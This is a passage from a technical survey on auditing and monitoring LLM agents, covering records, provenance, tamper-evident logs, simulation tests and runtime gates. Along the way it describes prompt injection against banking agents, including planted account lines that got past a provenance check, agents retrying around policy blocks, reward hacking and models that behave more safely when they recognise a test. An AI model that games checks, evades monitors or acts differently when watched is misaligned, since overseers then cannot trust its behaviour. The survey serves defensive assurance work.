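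An agent's records should include the actions it proposed, even those that were blocked. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked properly from the start or retried to get around the policy.

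An agent's records must include the time of each event, because the order of events isn't enough to check some rules. Kekatos and colleagues wrote artificial logs to test a rule that data may leave the system only if consent is less than 24 hours old. An export passed when it happened 12 hours after consent and failed when it happened 48 hours after, although the order of events was the same.

An approval needs an identifier as well as an issuer. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that one approval can authorise the same action several times when an agent retries a step, delegates it or resumes after a crash. They recommend storing each approval's use count outside the prompt, where a restart can't erase it.

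An event's record can't identify every relevant requirement when the event occurs, because someone may write one a year later. Storing each verdict as a separate entry that points to the events it is based on works better, because people can add new verdicts without changing old records.

### Current telemetry standards

Many companies already collect traces of their software, often with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that also covers generative AI. Shah and Kathrotia compared OpenTelemetry's records with their own format and found that they include timestamps, component roles and tool call identifiers, but not labels for how trustworthy or sensitive a source is, or a count of how often an approval has been used. Companies can add the missing fields without replacing their tracing systems, since the existing infrastructure can transport them.

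The standard records also leave out some changes to the information the agent is working from. When a run gets long, the software around the model often replaces older text with a summary. If a nurse wrote "don't change any medication without asking me" and the summary omits it, the later tool calls will not show why the agent stopped asking. Shah and Kathrotia therefore also record each write to memory, each return to an earlier state, and the input and output of each summarization step.

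They tested this on 240 artificial runs, half of which had inserted faults such as a dropped instruction or a reused approval. Their full record revealed 98.3% of the faults without false alarms. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7%, and OpenTelemetry records 23.3%, with false alarms on 35% of the normal runs. The test strongly favours their format, since they inserted the faults at the points it was designed to cover. The test shows that a complete log of tool calls can miss entire types of failure, but not how common those failures are in real use.

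### Where information came from

A chronological log shows the order of an agent's steps, but not which steps depended on earlier ones. Provenance tracing adds these dependencies. *From Agent Traces to Trust* represents a run as a graph that connects documents, tool results, memory entries and steps, and it distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, an outdated note in the hospital agent's memory might cause it to treat a symptom as routine, even though the note doesn't justify doing so. An engineer looking for the cause of the error needs to know that the note influenced the agent, while an auditor has to check whether any evidence supports the advice. The survey marks a link as only a candidate if content could have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has established that the source supports the claim.

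Kekatos and colleagues tested how much provenance helps with bank transfers. In their example, a legitimate run and an attack make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. The payee's account number appears among the past transactions in the legitimate run, but only in the text of an email in the attack. Flagging every transfer caused false alarms in 11 of 25 harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to payees not found in account data reduced that to 6, but the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

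Kekatos and colleagues got around the rule by planting a line that looked like an account entry and named the attacker, and 94% of the 403 flagged attacks then passed the check. They changed the rule to accept an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions give identical results on logs without planted lines, so ordinary testing would not have revealed that the first was unsafe. The software that performs the lookup should therefore fill in the source field, rather than copy it from text an attacker could write. This still fails if the attacker controls the lookup tool.

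### What hash chains and signatures establish

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log since the run. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the current record $r_i$ and the previous fingerprint:

$$c_i = H(r_i, c_{i-1})$$

If someone edits a record, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. But anyone who controls the entire log can edit the record and recompute the chain from there. A digital signature prevents this unless the person making the change has the signing key. If the company being audited holds the key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again. Shah and Kathrotia's security model explicitly excludes an operator who can rewrite the stored log. One protection against such rewriting is to regularly deposit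 the latest fingerprint with an outside party. This also reveals whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

Nian and colleagues rank a record's protection against tampering on four levels: none, storage that only allows additions, hash chains, and signatures. Signing an existing log does not raise the level of the entries already in it, because someone may have changed them before the signature. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found little reporting of tamper-evident records among the 71 works it reviewed.

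Even perfect protection only shows that a record has not changed since the system wrote it. If an agent sends an email through a channel that nobody logs, the chain has no gap. If a tool reports the wrong time for a blood sample, the signature protects the wrong time. An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with one that somebody else keeps, such as the bank's list of transfers. Finding false entries requires checking the tools and databases that supplied them.

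### From a log entry to a legal finding

Suppose one agent at a bank reads confidential documents about a merger at 9:00, and another sends a message to the trading desk at 9:20. Both actions are allowed. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reached the message. A list of actions can't show whether it did, even if every entry is signed.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) uses this kind of case to argue that a record must do two things before anyone can derive a finding of fact from it. It must assign events to the relevant legal categories, here inside information and a recipient not allowed to have it. It must also contain the relation at issue, here that the message derived from the documents. The relation depends on the question. To establish whether a person could have intervened, the record must show who had the authority to stop the agent and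 how much time they had. To establish whether an agent acted with valid authority, it must show when someone granted it, what it covered, and whether anyone had revoked it before the agent acted.

In each of Janssen's examples, two runs have the same plain log but different legal answers, so the argument follows from the general condition on records. Janssen's criterion may be hard to satisfy in practice because the parties may dispute whether a document counts as inside information, so the record should also show who or what assigned the label. Logging laws may not help much, since on Janssen's reading the EU AI Act's logging duty does not expressly require these categories and relations.

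Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, because a record with all the right labels can still be false. He has planned an experiment in which three groups of experts would answer the same questions, one from a plain log, one from a log with provenance, and one from a log with provenance and legal categories. His July 2026 report contains no results from it.

### Checking old runs against a new policy

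After an incident or a change of policy, an organisation may want to know which earlier runs broke the new rule. It cannot find out if the rule depends on a field that nobody recorded. Even when the records contain the necessary information, a language model that checks policies one at a time needs a lot of computation, because it has to reread every run for each policy.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had a model read each run once, without being shown any policy, and write a factual summary. The same model then checked each new policy against the summary alone. On runs from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents carry out a hidden harmful task, checking eight policies this way took about 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run, compared with 240,000 when the model reread the run for each policy. The method saves tokens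 from the second policy onward. On policies about recorded actions, checking the summaries was significantly more accurate than rereading for four of eight sets of policies, with no significant difference for the rest.

A summary records less than the full run, though, so it hides more of the differences between runs. The summaries did worse than the full runs when the evidence was in long files and command outputs, and when the policy concerned what a message said. They also caused false alarms in a telecom benchmark where customers operate some of the tools themselves, because the summaries often omitted who had acted. A clean summary therefore doesn't prove that the agent complied, and Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original runs and have a person review them before any serious decision.

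Recording the right fields can make the model unnecessary for simple policies. When logs contained the arguments of each call, a script that listed them did better than the summaries on policies about a single action. This was partly because the model had received half of the runs without their tool calls.

### Cost, storage and privacy

The measurements so far suggest that writing the structured entries slows agents very little and takes up little storage, though both groups cited here tested their own software. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, most types of entry took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and the average size was 524 bytes. At that size, a run of a thousand entries takes up about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day take up about half a terabyte. Aegis, a gate from Nian and colleagues' group that checks and signs every tool call, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds,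 while a model's response takes seconds.

These figures leave out the expensive parts. Full texts need their own storage, and screenshots from a thousand steps can take up gigabytes. Checking whether a summary has preserved every instruction requires another model call. Neither group measured the work of defining data types and approval events for each tool, which may well cost a company more than the storage. Keeping only the monitor's verdicts would be much cheaper, but then nobody could check the monitor for mistakes or apply a new policy to old runs.

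The harder objection concerns privacy, because a record detailed enough for an audit can contain medical data, private messages and account numbers, while data protection law requires organisations to collect no more than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not establish which privacy techniques would leave enough detail for an audit. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes, which are codes computed from the identifier and a secret key, and keeping full texts in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access. If the hashes did not depend on a secret key, anyone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying all possible numbers.

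How much an organisation can hide depends on the requirement. A keyed hash is enough to check that a payment went to the same account as the one in the lookup, since equal account numbers have equal hashes, but someone has to read an email to check that it contains no private information. If the chain covers only hashes of the texts, a hospital can delete the texts after 90 days and keep the chain intact, but it won't be able to check those runs against any new rule about what the agent told patients.

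## Simulation and what its results establish

In a simulation, developers can create the situation a requirement is about, whereas logs of real runs cover only the situations that customers or patients happened to create. But it is easy to read too much into a clean test report. The test suite may have hardly ever triggered the rule, or its simulated customers may behave unlike real ones.

### From a requirement to a stored result

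The rule against restoring a line once a record shows that its contract has ended comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at a phone company. To test the rule, developers set up a database in which a line is suspended and its contract ended on 31 January 2025. They give the agent tools that can read and change this database but can't reach real accounts. Another language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants.

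In one recorded run, the agent looked up the line, saw the end date, dealt with an overdue bill, restored the line anyway and handed the customer over to a person. The benchmark's built-in judge scored this run as a success because it required only the handover. The judge passed 22 of the 30 runs that broke the rule. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* found all 30 by checking the complete logs against the rule.

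A language model usually judges requirements that need interpretation, and someone has to check its judgments against people's. Tan and colleagues did this for 359 requirement-run pairs. Two people agreed on whether the requirement applied to the run in 98% of cases, while the model agreed with the human labels in 88.6%. The model's agreement fell to 81.9% when it also had to decide whether the agent had complied.

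An agent can behave differently each time, so developers run each scenario repeatedly. The telecom data contain four runs of each of 114 tasks. Developers who store the result as evidence should also name the judge and the model that played the customer, because replacing the simulated customer creates a different deployment.

A requirement usually needs more than one scenario. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose at least two for each regulation, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect and reject a violation. If the rule contains a number, they add cases just above and below it. For the hospital's 60-minute limit, these would be blood tests 59 and 61 minutes old. The suite also needs cases where the action is allowed, because an agent that never restores any line would otherwise pass every test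 of the telecom prohibition.

### How often the rule was really tested

A scenario written to test a rule may fail to test it, because the agent may take a path on which the rule never applies. Tan and colleagues call a requirement covered if its triggering condition occurred in a run, whether or not the agent then complied. They measured coverage on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with 202 instruction documents, and extracted 4,283 requirements from those documents.

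Across five combinations of agent software and model, the runs covered between 38.7% and 45.5% of the requirements attached to their tasks. Success rates were a poor guide to coverage. OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33% of the tasks and covered 43.7% of the requirements, whereas Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 53% and covered 38.7%. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on the model judge. The agent is not to blame for low coverage, since a task that only involves extracting text from a PDF gives it no reason to use the rest of a PDF manual. But low coverage means that a high benchmark score is no evidence about the untested instructions.

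Coverage also changes how we should read a violation rate. These are four of the twenty telecom rules:

| Rule | Runs where it applied | Runs that broke it | Share of all 456 runs | Share of runs where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't restore a line after a record shows an ended contract | 32 | 30 | 6.6% | 94% |
| Run a diagnostic after a device fix | 435 | 23 | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Check the network before working on the SIM card | 47 | 18 | 3.9% | 38% |
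| Read the line's record before restoring it | 83 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The agent nearly always ran the diagnostic and almost never respected the end of a contract, yet the first two rules look about equally well kept if violations are measured as a share of all runs. For the contract rule, that share depends on how many ended contracts the test designers happened to include, so they could halve it by adding ordinary customers, without changing the agent.

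### What zero failures can support

In the 456 recorded runs, seven of the twenty telecom rules applied at least once and had no violations. This result describes only those runs, so a claim about future runs needs an upper bound on the violation rate.

Suppose the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

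$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$, this is roughly $3/n$.

One telecom rule allows at most one tool call per message. It applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. Putting $n = 456$ into the formula gives an upper bound of 0.65% on the violation rate (the paper prints 0.66%, the value from the shortcut $3/n$). But these runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If nothing in a task leads the agent to make two calls at once, running it four times adds little evidence. Treating the 114 tasks as the independent units gives an upper bound of 2.6%, about four times as high.

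The lower figure would be valid for the agent's average violation rate on reruns of these same 114 tasks, but not for new customers with new problems. Even the 2.6% figure is valid only if the tasks are a random sample of what customers will ask, and they aren't, because designers wrote them for the benchmark.

The bound is weaker still for rules that apply less often. The rule that the agent must read a line's record before restoring the line applied in 83 runs, and the agent followed it every time. Each task was run four times, so those 83 runs come from at least 21 tasks and at most 83. The upper bound on the violation rate when the rule applies is therefore between 3.5% (if there were 83 tasks) and 13.3% (if there were 21).

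To support a bound of 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a violation. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. Even an agent that breaks the rule in one of 2,000 runs, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation.

All of this assumes that the judge detects every violation, which more runs can't ensure. If it detects 80% of violations, the 2.6% bound becomes 3.2%, because the test limits only the rate of detected violations.

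### Estimating failures too rare to count

For failures that happen once in 100,000 runs, simple counting becomes impractical. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, put the cost of estimating such a rate to within 10% at about ten million samples. Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, needs about 100,000. It replaces the rare event with a series of more common ones, $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_L$, each contained in the one before, with the failure as the last:

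$$P(F_L) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \dots \times P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

Suppose the failure is advice based on data more than 60 minutes old. The developer simulates 20,000 runs and finds that the worst tenth used data at least 20 minutes old. From those runs, the developer generates 20,000 new variants that all use data at least 20 minutes old, and again looks at the worst tenth. If the threshold reaches 60 minutes at the fifth step, the estimated probability of failure is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a closely related method, which also sets each threshold from the latest observed scores.

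The age of data is a convenient score because it shows how close a harmless run came to failure. Most agent failures have no such score. For example, it is unclear what would count as being halfway to leaking a diagnosis. The ideal score would be the probability that a partly finished run will end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that nobody can compute this score directly, because it requires a sum over every possible continuation and, before the first word, it equals the probability that the developer wanted to estimate. A model could learn to predict the score, but it would have very few failures to learn from.

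Wang and colleagues use a learned score based on a model's internal representations. In their language-model experiment, they estimated the rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, though the reference values themselves were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks often worked, and jailbreaks were rare partly because they multiplied the attacks' success rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in a thousand. They say the method does not cover open-ended deployment.

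Their guarantee also gives only a lower bound on the risk, while a requirement that the risk stay below some limit needs an upper bound. Provided that the estimates at each stage don't run high on average, there is at most a 5% chance that the final estimate is more than 20 times the true probability. If the estimate is one in 10,000, the developer can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least one in 200,000, but it could still be one in 100. The method can therefore disprove a safety claim when the lower bound is above the limit, but it can't establish that the risk is below the limit.

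A developer would also need a simulator that can save and restore its whole state, because the method has to generate new variants from intermediate stages and stored logs don't allow this.

### Generating scenarios for a certificate

Tuan and Sanyal propose to connect regulations, scenarios and a release decision. They start from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. They use it to derive an operational envelope, which lists the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and level of autonomy. For example, an agent that screens bank transactions may flag a transfer or file a report, but may not approve a loan. Software would then generate scenarios from each regulation, business metric and permitted action.

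The resulting trust certificate contains the envelope, scenarios, results, verdict, date and a digital signature. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved, one that passes at least 80% but less than 95% needs human review, and one that passes less than 80% may not go into production. The certificate should also require the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations.

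The experiment tested only scenario generation. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 60 suites of 30 scenarios each, using four kinds of input and covering five combinations of industry and country in the United States and Vietnam. Tuan and Sanyal compared the suites with a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. They also inserted 25 faults into agents' instructions, such as a wrong solvency threshold, and checked how many the scenarios exposed.

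| Information given to the generating model | Requirements covered | Faults detected in execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Five user personas and six scenario types | 33% | 53% |
| Text excerpts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than the personas (48.3% against 33.1%), and this advantage reappeared when two other models generated the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This matters because a plain prompt takes almost no effort, while an ontology needs experts to build and maintain it. The ontology did not improve fault detection. Claude's ontology-based suite detected only 40% of faults, but that low rate may be peculiar to Claude, since the suites from Gemma and Qwen detected 51% and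 56%.

The 48% coverage is far below the 95% the certificate requires. The suites were small, and Tuan and Sanyal deliberately withheld 30% of the ontology's regulatory constraints from the generator, so a full-sized suite might reach higher coverage. Still, no agent in the study met the 95% threshold for approval. Tuan and Sanyal call their thresholds illustrative and have not calibrated them against real incidents. The software that would run the simulations and block uncertified agents is only a proposed design, although they write in their introduction that a simulation gate caught a fault in a Vietnamese bank's screening agent.

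The evaluation was not independent. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the scenarios, including its own. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist used to test it, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The paper discloses all of this and reports the unfavourable results.

The certificate's signature ties it to the agent's code, model version and ontology version, but not to outside tools or their data, so the certificate would stay valid even if either changed. The pass rate also combines scenarios of very different importance, so an agent could pass 950 of 1,000 scenarios and get approval even if all 50 failures were missed matches against a sanctions list. A separate result for each requirement would prevent that.

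### Simulated customers compared with people

Whether test results carry over to real customers depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They compared these people with 31 language models playing the same role, keeping the agent and tasks the same. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, rarely showed real uncertainty and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people complained. This "easy mode", as Zhou and colleagues call it, gave the agent a higher success rate than it achieved with people.

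An index from 0 to 100 combines six measures of how similar simulated customers are to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Much of the gap comes from style, which may not matter for a given requirement. For tasks of similar difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

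*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulations made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the results. The simulated users matched real users least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A hospital that serves many such patients would therefore have less reason to trust its simulation results for them.

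Both studies mainly concern success and conversation quality, not violations of particular rules. Tests with a cooperative simulated customer probably miss some violations, because that customer won't argue at length with the agent about, for example, a suspended line. Checking this would require counting how often each rule applied and how often the agent broke it, with both kinds of customer.

### Attack prompts and ordinary use

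Many safety tests use prompts chosen to make a model fail. These tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they measure how often the model fails under attack, not in ordinary use. If an agent fails in 20% of attacks and one conversation in a thousand is an attack, attacks cause failures in about 0.02% of all conversations. This estimate depends on a guess about how common attacks are, and it excludes failures with ordinary users.

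Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

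When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 84% of cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the tests predicted the direction correctly in 54% of cases, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation. The simulation's predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was not significantly better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, though it did better in eight of the eleven categories with a substantial change.

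The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, so that any difference from its real rate had to come from the test environment rather than from outdated conversations. The environment was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

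This is the best evidence so far that developers can predict rates of misbehaviour before release. However, OpenAI evaluated its own method, and updated it after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the reserved real-world results. Most of the study concerned single replies in ChatGPT. An agent that acts over 50 steps depends much more on its tools, so the study's main source of error would probably matter more. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating the tools in OpenAI's internal agents.

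### Agents that recognise a test

A realistic scenario can still mislead if the agent realises it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 work by Berglund and colleagues in which leading models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. It also cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions. Across models, stated awareness of a test often accompanies safer behaviour, so test results may be too favourable.

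The obvious way to check whether an agent recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports very few such remarks in its test environments, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

If an agent obeys a rule only when it thinks it is being tested, 3,000 runs without a failure support an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate in tests but no bound on its failure rate in real use, and more runs won't change that. Basing scenarios on real conversations reduces the problem. In the OpenAI study, the measured rate of test recognition in regenerated conversations was close to the rate in real traffic and much lower than in conventional tests.

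### Correcting the scenarios with field data

After release, a company can use logs to find which situations occur and how often, and then recalculate the violation rates it estimated from tests. The telecom agent broke the rule about ended contracts in 94% of the test runs where it applied. If the situation arises in 1% of real calls, the company should expect violations in about 0.9% of calls, rather than the 6.6% seen in the test suite. This estimate assumes that the agent treats real customers with ended contracts as it treated simulated ones, which the company can check by examining a sample of those calls.

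Developers can also use logs to find gaps in the test suite. If a rule applies in real use but never in the tests, they should add a scenario for it. Williams and colleagues also search the regenerated replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list, add them, and finalise the grading instructions before making predictions. In a retrospective test, this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. After a release, they look for important misbehaviour that the list missed.

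Field data also go out of date. In the OpenAI data, rates often varied more while a model was in use than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

An outside auditor usually has no access to such logs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got weaker but still informative predictions. No comparable public collection exists for a hospital's agent, so an auditor would have to rely on cases the hospital selects.

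## Runtime monitors and execution gates

A company can use tests before release to estimate how often to expect violations, but not which customers or patients they will affect. A monitor checks each real run as it happens. Each time it receives an event, every monitor updates its stored state, evaluates the requirement, decides what to do and records its verdict. For a gate, the event is a proposed action, and the decision is whether to allow it.

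### A payment rule, step by step

Take the rule that a payment needs an earlier approval by someone other than the agent. With the operators introduced for requirements, and $p$ for one particular payment with its payee and amount, the rule is:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall p\,\big(\mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{pay}(p)) \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\exists u\,(u \neq \mathrm{agent} \land \mathrm{Approve}(u,p))\big)$$

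The gate evaluates the right-hand side whenever the agent proposes a payment. It doesn't have to reread the log, because it can update "once" step by step. Let $a_t(p)$ be true if someone other than the agent approves $p$ at step $t$. Then

$$o_t(p) = a_t(p) \lor o_{t-1}(p)$$

is true if anyone has approved $p$ so far. The stored state is simply a list of approved payments:

| Event | Stored approvals afterwards | Decision |
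|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent proposes payment A | None | Refuse |
| 2. The agent calls a tool named "confirm payment" for A | None | None needed |
| 3. The account holder approves A | A | None needed |
| 4. The agent proposes payment B | A | Refuse |
| 5. The agent proposes A | A | Allow |
| 6. The bank executes A | A | None needed |
| 7. The agent proposes A again | A | Allow |

Event 2 shows why the rule specifies who gives the approval. In one of the stored runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. Their general rule didn't check who had approved the deletion, so it counted the tool call as an approval and raised no alarm.

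At event 7, the agent uses one approval to pay the same bill twice. To prevent this, the rule must limit each approval to one payment, and the monitor must delete A from its list at event 6. If approvals expire, the monitor must also store their times.

### What different monitors can conclude

Monitors for agents fall into four families:

| Family | What it reads | What it can conclude | How it typically fails |
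|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on single actions | The proposed action and the current state | This action breaks the rule | Misses harm that depends on earlier events |
| Rules over history | The action and stored facts about earlier events | This run has broken the rule | Events are missing or in the wrong category |
| Probabilistic prediction | A simplified current state and statistics from earlier runs | A violation is likely | The statistics are sparse, outdated or too coarse |
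| Language models as judges | Any text in the run | The run probably breaks the requirement | Error rates differ greatly between judges |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules on single actions. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user. The monitor can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

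In tests with a simulated household robot, these rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so the tests don't measure how well the rules work on hazards nobody described.

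The results for a coding agent are less clear-cut. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs (79%) that the agent tried to run after risky instructions. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and found that 58 of them, about one in six, were harmless.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules for the robot. They report a precision of 95.6% (the share of alarms that were right) and a recall of 71.0% (the share of hazards caught), but they also describe the 95.6% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall. One rule didn't cover the hazard of putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. Another, based on a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, banned all pouring, including watering plants.

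Checking a rule on a single action took one to three milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run. The checking time excludes waiting for a person to answer when the rule requires it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such gates can raise task success by preventing wrong database changes that the agent could not have recovered from.

Rules that check the history of a run can distinguish two identical payments when only one has an approval, but their warnings must also come in time. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 1,931 successful attacks. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of them and only at that call in another 18%, while no rule fired in the remaining 30%. A gate could act on both early and last-call warnings because it checks each call before it executes. A person watching the run would have had little time to respond, because the early warnings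 came a median of one tool call before the harmful one.

The same rules perform very differently across types of work. In banking tasks, they flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs, while in travel tasks they flagged 17% and 11%. On R-Judge, they flagged only 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones, because most of the harm was in the content of messages, which these rules don't check.

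The monitor also has to categorize each tool correctly before it can apply a rule. Kekatos and colleagues categorized tools by keyword, which matched human labels exactly for 47 of 54 tools. With other reasonable mappings, the false alarm rate on the attack benchmark ranged from 26% to 44%, so a monitor with a correct formula can still make mistakes if a tool is badly labelled.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

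A rule usually reports a violation when it is about to happen, which can be too late. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that raises an alarm at ten minutes is too late if the robot needs two minutes to get back.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the probability that a run will stay safe. They describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether its time away has reached the limit. Each possible combination is a state. They then count how often earlier runs moved from one state to another. If $n(s,s')$ is the number of moves from $s$ to $s'$, $n(s)$ the number of all moves from $s$, and $k(s)$ the number of states that could follow, the estimated probability is:

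$$\hat P(s' \mid s) = \frac{n(s,s') + 1}{n(s) + k(s)}$$

Adding one to each count keeps the monitor from treating a move as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The risk $r(s)$ of ever reaching the unsafe state is 1 in that state, 0 wherever it is out of reach, and otherwise the average risk of the next states:

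$$r(s) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\, r(s')$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stove is on and the robot is away. At each step, there's a 70% chance that the robot returns and turns off the stove, a 20% chance that nothing changes, and a 10% chance that it reaches the time limit. The risk $r$ of reaching the time limit then satisfies $r = 0.2r + 0.1$, so the risk is 12.5% and the probability of staying safe is 87.5%. A monitor would intervene if it required a 90% probability of staying safe, but not if it required 70%.

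The ProbGuard team tested the method on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent. The threshold is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

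Under the strictest setting, at least 87% of runs ended with neither a hazard nor a finished task. Warning the agent preserved most of its usefulness, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

They also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives. At 50%, the false alarm rate was 75%, and at 70%, the monitor flagged every safe drive. The 30% threshold gave up to 15.8 seconds of warning, but less than one second in three of the seven scenarios. In one of those three, the average warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds needed to compute the risk.

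The probabilities come from only 30 runs per task or scenario. ProbGuard calculates that a formal guarantee would need 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving model, and that a stronger guarantee would need 530 to about 100,000 for the household model. Even with that many runs, the guarantee would assume that the chosen facts include everything relevant about the past. If a robot that has ignored one warning is more likely to ignore the next, this model won't represent that.

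Prediction can be fast if the monitor calculates the risk of every state in advance, which reduced the delay for household tasks from 430 milliseconds to less than 50. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an even faster monitor, which learns typical patterns of steps and replays a run in 0.006 milliseconds. On a set of coding tasks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904, but a high F1 score is easy to get when most runs fail. Its lift was only 1.02, which on the usual definition means that its alarms were right 2% more often than alarms on randomly chosen runs. With a stricter threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

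### Language models as judges

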